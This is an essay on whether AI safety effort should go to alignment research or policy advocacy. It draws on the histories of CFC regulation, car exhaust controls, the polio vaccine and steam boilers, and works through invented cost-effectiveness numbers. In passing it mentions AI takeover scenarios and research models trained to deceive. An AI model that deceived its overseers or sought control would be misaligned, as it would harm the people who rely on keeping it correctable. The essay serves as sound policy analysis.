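Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into wide use as refrigerants and spray propellants after their discovery in 1928. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. A few countries, including the United States, restricted them. Most other countries did little until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that was far larger than expected.

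The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Members met regularly to review the evidence and tightened the limits, so by 1996 rich countries had stopped making CFCs for most purposes. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated, using a model of a world without the treaty, that the agreement will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

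Accounts differ on whether the substitutes or the treaty came first. Jehn (2026) writes that the big producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont pushed for rules because it was well placed to sell them. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) reports that DuPont called substitutes technically impossible for years, then announced workable ones shortly after the signing.

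Both views are partly right, because research on CFC substitutes began before the Montreal Protocol, but the products reached the market after it. DuPont studied possible substitutes in the 1970s and dropped the work around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring some to market in about five years if customers had a reason to buy them.

The treaty also gave countries a reason to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, and rich members paid into a fund to help developing countries switch. According to the International Science Council, Charles Sabel and David Victor credit the treaty's institutions with pushing industries to experiment and learn. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* notes that affordable substitutes helped, and cautions that this would be hard to repeat for other problems.

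The results weren't perfect. Farmers who used the soil fumigant methyl bromide delayed a ban for years by claiming that it would disrupt markets. Emissions of some banned substances rose again in the 2010s until governments reined them in. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce those too. Weinberg had warned that technical solutions tend to "replace one social problem with another".

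Jehn points out that trade restrictions worked for CFCs because CFCs were a narrow class of goods made by a few companies, and advanced AI chips are similar. But CFC makers sold many other chemicals, whereas oil companies have little to sell besides oil. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to oil companies in this respect.

### Car exhaust

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at Caltech, showed that sunlight turned car exhaust into Los Angeles smog. Carmakers did little about it for more than a decade. In 1964 California approved four exhaust devices made by other companies. Under state law, that approval made such devices compulsory on new cars from the 1966 model year. The carmakers had said they needed until 1967, but soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own devices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution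 controls. The carmakers settled without a trial.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required cuts of about 90 per cent in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No carmaker had a production car that could meet these limits, and the law left engineers to work out how to do it.

The main solution was the catalytic converter, which turns most of the pollutants into less harmful gases. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built catalysts for exhaust in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined them. The EPA therefore added a second rule, which made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had converters.

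Carmakers won a one-year delay of the full limits from the EPA in 1973 and further delay from Congress. They didn't meet the original target for hydrocarbons until about 1980, or the one for carbon monoxide until about 1981. Even so, the Clean Air Act is the best of these examples of a law producing a technical solution that the industry hadn't produced by itself. The EPA says new cars emit about 99 per cent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

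This kind of law needs a limit that officials can measure. An inspector can put a car on a test stand and measure how many grams of carbon monoxide it emits per mile. Nobody can measure how likely a superhuman system is to seize control, so Congress couldn't simply order a 90 per cent cut in that risk.

### A vaccine that needed little compulsion

All four cases ended in regulation, so a supporter of technical work could fairly object to the selection. The polio vaccine was a technical remedy that spread mostly because people wanted it. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952, its worst year. After a trial involving 1.8 million children, the government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine in April 1955. Parents queued for it, and by 1957 the number of cases had fallen to about 5,500. Most state laws requiring the vaccine for schoolchildren came later.

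Government still played a large part, helping to pay for the polio vaccine and regulating its makers, though poorly at first. Within weeks of licensing, batches from Cutter Laboratories containing live virus had paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials suspended the programme, tightened the manufacturing tests and restarted it. Families chose the vaccine freely, but their trust in it depended on regulation of its makers.

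Steam boilers on land are a less successful example. According to *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980), their explosions killed many people and led to frequent demands for action, but Britain never set up regular state inspection. *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* (Fressoz) contrasts Britain's reliance on self-regulation with France's government safety standards.

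### Order, dependence and speed

| Case | Remedy available | Effective rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Institute's report, 1836 | 1852 | Explosion rate fell by three-quarters |
| Seat belts | 1949 | 1968 to fit them; from 1984 to wear them | Use tripled in about three years |
| CFCs | Possible substitutes by about 1980, products from about 1990 | 1987 | Rich countries had largely stopped production by 1996 |
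| Car exhaust | Early catalysts in the 1950s, usable on cars by 1974 | 1970 | Converters on most new cars by the 1975 model year |
| Polio vaccine | 1955 | Little needed at first | Cases 90 per cent below the 1952 peak by 1957 |

Boilers and seat belts had technical fixes before the law required them, whereas regulation turned CFC substitutes and exhaust controls from laboratory possibilities into products. The difference seems to depend on whom the danger hurts. A vaccinated child benefits directly. A steamboat owner lost his boat in an explosion, so he had some reason to buy a better pump, though the passengers bore most of the risk. A driver gained almost nothing from cleaning up his own exhaust, and carmakers did almost nothing about it until governments made them.

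An AI developer that lost control of its system would be a victim along with everyone else, so its position is most like the steamboat owner's. If the comparison holds, developers would improve steadily on their own, as Green-Lowe and others expect, but more slowly than under a good rule.

Technical fixes and regulation also usually depended on each other in these cases. The 1838 boiler law, which had penalties but no test, failed, and the 1852 law included a test. The catalytic converter needed a law to get lead out of petrol, and the seat belt needed one to get people to wear it. Only the vaccine came close to working without a rule about its use.

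Effective regulation usually took a long time. Thirty-six years passed between the first deadly steamboat explosion and an effective law, about 18 between Haagen-Smit's work and the exhaust limits, and 13 between the prediction about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Only the ozone case would fit within Erdil's median of 14 years to full automation, and none would fit within Kokotajlo's one or two. Advocates of AI policy can reply that people have been warning about AI for at least a decade, so some of the time needed has already passed. Once there was an effective rule, change came quickly, within about a year on the rivers and four years for cars.

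### Writers who compare AI with these cases

Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* compares AI with the large steam machines that companies once called too complex for hurried safety rules, and recalls that disasters followed. It credits the American Society of Mechanical Engineers with making the dangers understandable by demanding risk analysis and transparency. Nancy Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994) had already drawn a similar parallel with ordinary software.

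Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, compares California's vetoed SB 1047 with old safety laws. He counts the steamboat acts among the regulations that failed to prevent harm, which seems too harsh on the 1852 law. He also includes the Red Flag Acts, which did harm of their own. The best-known, a British law of 1865, required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle and carry a red flag.

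Lindsey argues that regulation of new technology succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and some way to adapt, and SB 1047 had a serious flaw on the last point. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost over $100 million. Officials could later change the first number but couldn't lower the second. One projection put the cost of such a training run at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029, which means the law would have stopped covering many powerful models. The Montreal Protocol avoided that problem because its members kept meeting to revise the limits.

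### Technologies that could fail many times

A serious weakness of the comparison is that these technologies failed often, visibly and locally. More than 200 steamboats blew up in three decades, and engineers learned from each wreck while legislators gained a reason to act. ASME, the engineers' society, describes the consequences of nineteenth-century boiler explosions as "locally focused". Langlois and colleagues could tell a useless law from a useful one only because they had 36 years of explosions to count.

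The AI incidents of 2026 are of this kind, and the history of boilers may be a fair guide to how engineers and governments will deal with similar ones. It is a much poorer guide to an AI takeover, after which engineers and governments might not get a second try.

Ozone depletion is the closest match to AI, because scientists predicted a worldwide danger from theory and most governments acted before it had done much harm. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine. But ozone loss was gradual, instruments could track it, and the damage is reversible. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066.

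Researchers can sometimes cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them, as the Franklin Institute did when it burst boilers in a quarry. The nearest equivalent in alignment research is Hubinger's model organisms, which researchers make misaligned on purpose. A boiler in a quarry bursts for the same physical reasons as one on a steamboat, but nobody knows whether a small model trained to deceive does so for the same reasons that a superhuman system would.

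## Whether the likelier success is the right choice

The argument for technical work assumes that effort should go where success is likelier. That sounds obvious partly because people use "the surer bet" to mean four different things:

- the chance that a whole field reaches its goal, such as a method that keeps superhuman systems safe
- the expected benefit, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together
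- the marginal effect, which is the difference that the next dollar or the next person makes
- the chance that one person's own contribution decides the outcome

A field can do better on the first two and worse on the others. Someone deciding where to give money or spend a career mostly needs to know the marginal effect of their own contribution, because everyone already in the field will keep working either way.

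### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many donors and career advisers estimate the marginal effect with a formula from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more effort}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

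Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve, and 80,000 Hours measures it for a doubling of effort. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more person would increase the existing effort, so it falls as a field grows. A 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving 10 per cent of it.

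The number of people in each field shows how neglected it is. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on everything else, including governance. By those figures, governance is only slightly more neglected than technical research. But only about 80 of the 500 work for groups that the post classifies as advocacy. Most of the others work for research institutes and official bodies such as the EU's AI Office.

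These figures are rough. The post counts staff at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics, and one commenter noted that it left out several Chinese groups. It also lists only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. The governance count may be too high, because a commenter from a centre listed with 25 governance staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The table uses the counts of 600 and 80. All the other inputs are invented, to show how the less likely option can win.

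| | Alignment research | Policy advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field succeeds | 60% | 10% |
| Takeover risk that success would remove | 20 points | 20 points |
| Expected benefit of the whole field | 12 points | 2 points |
| People now | 600 | 80 |
| Doubling the effort raises the chance by | 5 points | 2 points |
| One extra person raises the chance by | 0.008 points | 0.025 points |
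| Expected cut in risk from that person | 0.0017 points | 0.005 points |
| Chance that this person decides the outcome | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Research is six times as likely to succeed, and doubling it does more good than doubling advocacy. But an extra advocate does three times as much good as an extra researcher, because one person is a much larger proportional addition to 80 advocates than to 600 researchers. The formula doesn't include each field's chance of success, which the argument for technical work relies on.

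The advantage is fragile, though. If doubling the number of advocates added only two-thirds of a point instead of two, the two choices would tie. 80,000 Hours regards anything less than roughly a thirtyfold difference between two problems as a close call, since every input is a guess. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one. "Policy advocacy" is narrower than "alignment research", and some narrow technical areas have even fewer people than advocacy does. The 2025 count includes fewer than ten people at active groups working on the kind of theory that MIRI started.

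Neglect is also a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons. The limits US charity law puts on lobbying are a bad reason from a donor's point of view, because they are unrelated to whether lobbying works. A well-founded belief that more lobbying would achieve nothing would be a good reason.

### Dickens's case for funding advocates

Michael Dickens argued for more advocacy in a September 2025 report commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities. He writes that research reduces risk only if companies and governments act on it, so somebody has to brief officials and draft legislation. He cites quick estimates that advocacy gets less than a tenth as much money as research, along with Green-Lowe's finding that governance has three researchers for every advocate. AI companies also fund safety research, but he thinks most of their policy spending goes toward opposing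 safety rules.

He also argues that much current safety work would be most useful if AI that radically transforms society were more than 15 years away, while forecasts put the chance of its arriving within five to ten years at 25 to 75 per cent.

Dickens thinks neither research nor policy is likely to prevent extinction. He is more hopeful about policy because people know enough about alignment to say that they are nowhere near solving it, but it is less clear what it would take to pass good rules. He also cited public support for regulation, SB 1047's narrow failure, and a good chance that Congress would be friendlier after the 2026 elections. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses that November, but Congress hasn't yet passed a law on frontier AI.

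He admits that he made no serious attempt to measure spending on each side, has no background in policy, and spent only an hour on some topics in his report. He says that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why. He answers that advocates have to take the risk at some point, because no law passes without them. That is true, but it doesn't help a donor tell which groups will do good and which will do harm.

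His own donations clearly go against the idea that people should back whatever is most likely to succeed. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he agrees with critics that a pause on frontier AI isn't feasible, and writes, "I don't think it's going to work." He supports it anyway as the least bad plan, and says he will give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress.

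### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, and guesses about alignment range from as hard as building the steam engine to as hard as solving P versus NP. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) introduced a series of essays in which Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a rule for such cases.

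Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem has a fixed difficulty. People solve it completely once they have put in that much effort, and not before. If they don't know the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten, he suggests treating every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain it. If *x* is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and *y* is the most, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

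$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Each doubling of total effort then adds the same chance of success, so the thousandth year of work adds far more than the hundred-thousandth.

Suppose solving alignment takes between 1,000 and 1 million researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing the required total. If researchers have already spent 4,000 researcher-years without success, they have ruled out the first two doublings, and each of the remaining eight has about a 1 in 8 chance. One more researcher-year would then have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of solving the problem.

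If the worst case were 10 million researcher-years instead of 1 million, that chance would fall only to about 1 in 31,000. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors, because even large errors about how hard a problem is have a much smaller effect on the logarithm. He thinks that if an easy solution is plausible, the possibility that the problem is extremely hard will seldom change the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

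The same invented range also gives a chance of success before a deadline:

| Time and workforce | Researcher-years added | Chance of a solution in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, 600 people | 1,200 | 5% |
| Fifteen years, 600 people | 9,000 | 21% |
| Two years, 600 people and AI agents doing the work of 60,000 | 121,200 | 62% |

The last row is the best case for research on short timelines. If nobody knows how hard alignment is, multiplying the effort by a hundred could easily be enough, and there is no comparable way to multiply votes in the Senate. But the calculation assumes that agents' work counts as much as people's, and work that nobody can check may not count, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. With a hundred times the effort, the rule also makes an additional researcher much less valuable, unless she does something the agents can't, such as judging their results.

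The rule applies only to someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. Dickens, for example, is fairly sure that alignment needs far more work than anybody has done, so he expects almost nothing from the next few doublings. He is less sure what good regulation would take, so he sees more chance of success there soon. The rule also fits poorly if part of the work has to wait. If researchers can't test a method properly until much stronger models exist, extra effort now can't bring the solution forward by much.

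Cotton-Barratt thinks the method may also suit political lobbying. It fits lobbying less well than science, where a problem doesn't get harder because more people are working on it. A company that sees a bill gaining support can hire more lobbyists, which raises the effort needed to pass the bill. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face can also suddenly lower that effort.

When a problem's difficulty is unknown, repeated failures could mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. MIRI was in this position when it couldn't say why its 2017 programme had failed. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone choosing between pursuing existing approaches and spending resources to look for new ones. In the model, the best search alternates between new approaches and old ones, which is a reason not to give up on a field, or on a single method, after its first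 failures.

### Reasons to want a sure thing

Some people would choose the likelier success even if the other option scored higher on the formula. One reason is caution, since most people prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. Another is distrust of tiny probabilities, because a large enough prize can make almost any project look worthwhile, however unlikely it is to succeed. A third is the risk of self-deception, since funders who expect most of their projects to fail can explain away every failure and may never find out that they are bad at choosing projects.

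Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016) is the best-known defence of backing unlikely successes. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy resembles a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The usual example is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which led to the high-yielding wheat of the Green Revolution.

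Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it has no inherent preference for low or high risk. It expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as it predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

*High-risk high-reward philanthropy* includes an objection to this comparison with investing. An investor in a failed start-up loses only the investment, but a failed project on AI risk can leave everyone in more danger. A donor therefore has to subtract possible harms before counting a long shot as a good bet.

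Caution can favor the less certain project. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of risk aversion in *On the desire to make a difference*. Someone may want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world, which would often strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, or may want to avoid the risk that their own donation achieves nothing. Only the second kind gives a clear reason to prefer the surer project.

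Greaves and colleagues argue that people with the second kind of aversion sometimes choose what is plainly worse for the world. One of their examples applies to AI if its labels are changed slightly. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a donor can fund either a project that helps a little in both cases or an emergency plan that helps only if alignment is hard. The numbers are scores for how good each outcome is.

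| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| No donation | 10 | 0 |
| Steady project | 20 | 10 |
| Emergency plan | 10 | 21 |

The steady project adds 10 whatever happens, so a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will choose it. But the world has an even chance of ending up with 10 or 20 under the steady project, and an even chance of 10 or 21 under the emergency plan. Anyone who cares only about how things turn out should prefer the emergency plan, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

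The same preference can leave a group worse off. In another example, two donors each choose between saving slightly fewer than two lives for certain and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one pays off. If both donors gamble, they are certain to save four lives in total, and if both play safe, they save slightly fewer. Research and policy are partly linked in a similar way, because cheap technical fixes do best if alignment is easy and a halt does most good if it is hard.

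These arguments don't show that wanting to make a difference personally is wrong. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who want this are often seeking meaning in their own lives, and they say only that this motive isn't pure benevolence. *Better difference-making views* replies that some versions of the preference avoid the problems, for example by not always comparing a choice with doing nothing.

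Distrust of tiny probabilities is a weaker objection here than it sounds. Greaves told 80,000 Hours that the chance of one person's contribution tipping the balance on extinction is "minuscule", and the donor in her paper faces odds of perhaps one in a trillion trillion. The invented odds of 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 12,000 are far better than the donor's. Someone who still refuses to act on them has a reason to leave AI risk alone, but no reason to prefer alignment research, because the objection applies equally to research and advocacy.

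Self-deception is the best of the three reasons. The remedy is to look for projects that can fail early and visibly, rather than ones that will probably succeed. MIRI graded its own research forecasts each year, and a funder can ask the same of an advocacy group by agreeing in advance how many legislators it should brief or which clause it should get into a bill. If the group misses those targets twice, the funder has learned something useful about it, whatever its excuse.

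### Why a field should spread its effort

Because of diminishing returns, a field shouldn't put everyone on the single best option. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, the best division of people is proportional to importance times tractability. If someone thinks that product is six times as high for research as for advocacy, the 680 people in the earlier example should split into about 583 in research and 97 in advocacy. Even that person would want slightly more advocates than the 80 there are now.

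Spreading effort also protects against being wrong about how hard alignment is, and lets people learn which methods work. 80,000 Hours calls this the portfolio approach, and advises members of a group to ask how the group's overall division of effort should change and what each of them does better than the others.

An individual can go where they add the most instead of copying the portfolio, because adding an 81st advocate to 80 barely changes the value of the next one. They also lose a lot by dividing their time, because skills in either field take years to build. The exception is a funder so large that its money alone uses up the best opportunities.

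Personal fit can outweigh every other factor. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. That applies most to researchers and founders, and much less to donors, because money is equally useful whoever gives it. People also tend to underestimate how good they could become at something new.

### A donor with a million dollars

Suppose the donor can pay for five people for a year, at $200,000 each. On the invented figures above, five researchers would raise the chance that research succeeds by about 0.04 percentage points, and five advocates would raise the chance that policy succeeds by about 0.125 points. If success on either side cuts takeover risk by 20 points, the expected cut is 0.008 points for research and 0.025 for advocacy.

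Two adjustments shrink the gap. First, US law gives no tax deduction for gifts that fund unlimited lobbying. If a deduction is worth 35 cents in the dollar, a deductible gift of $1.54 million costs the donor the same as $1 million to a lobbying group, so the advantage of advocacy falls from three times to about two. Second, if a quarter of the advocacy money goes to campaigns that do as much harm per dollar as the rest do good, the benefit halves and the two options come out about equal.

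So the donor's judgement of particular groups matters more than the choice of field. Advocacy is the better use of the money if the donor can tell a careful group from a careless one, or can rely on someone who can. One group could easily be too small to use the whole gift well, since a million dollars is more than three times what the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025. If the donor prefers research, the money would probably go furthest on work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent testing or alignment methods for systems whose output people can't check.

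### A machine-learning graduate

The graduate's skills change the answer much more. Suppose she would be twice as productive as a typical alignment researcher, but only half as productive as a typical advocate. Her chance of deciding the outcome is then about 1 in 6,000 in research and 1 in 8,000 in advocacy, so research is the better choice for her despite the crowding. On these figures, research is better only if her productivity relative to others in the field would be more than three times as high in research as in advocacy.

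She also has to ask what would happen without her. If she takes a post at a leading laboratory and the next applicant would have done the job 80 per cent as well, she contributes only the other 20 per cent. Technical groups often have more promising junior applicants than their senior staff can supervise, so her contribution could be small. It would be larger if she started work that nobody else was going to do. Her timeline matters too, since a five-year doctorate makes sense on Erdil's forecast but would finish too late on Kokotajlo's.

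A third option is a technical job that serves governance. Regulators need people who can test a model and tell whether a developer's safety claims are true, and any treaty would need engineers who can detect hidden training runs. The EU's AI Office may have too few staff to supervise the companies it regulates. A graduate who joined it would use her strongest skill in a place where few people have it, and she would see for herself whether the rules change anything.
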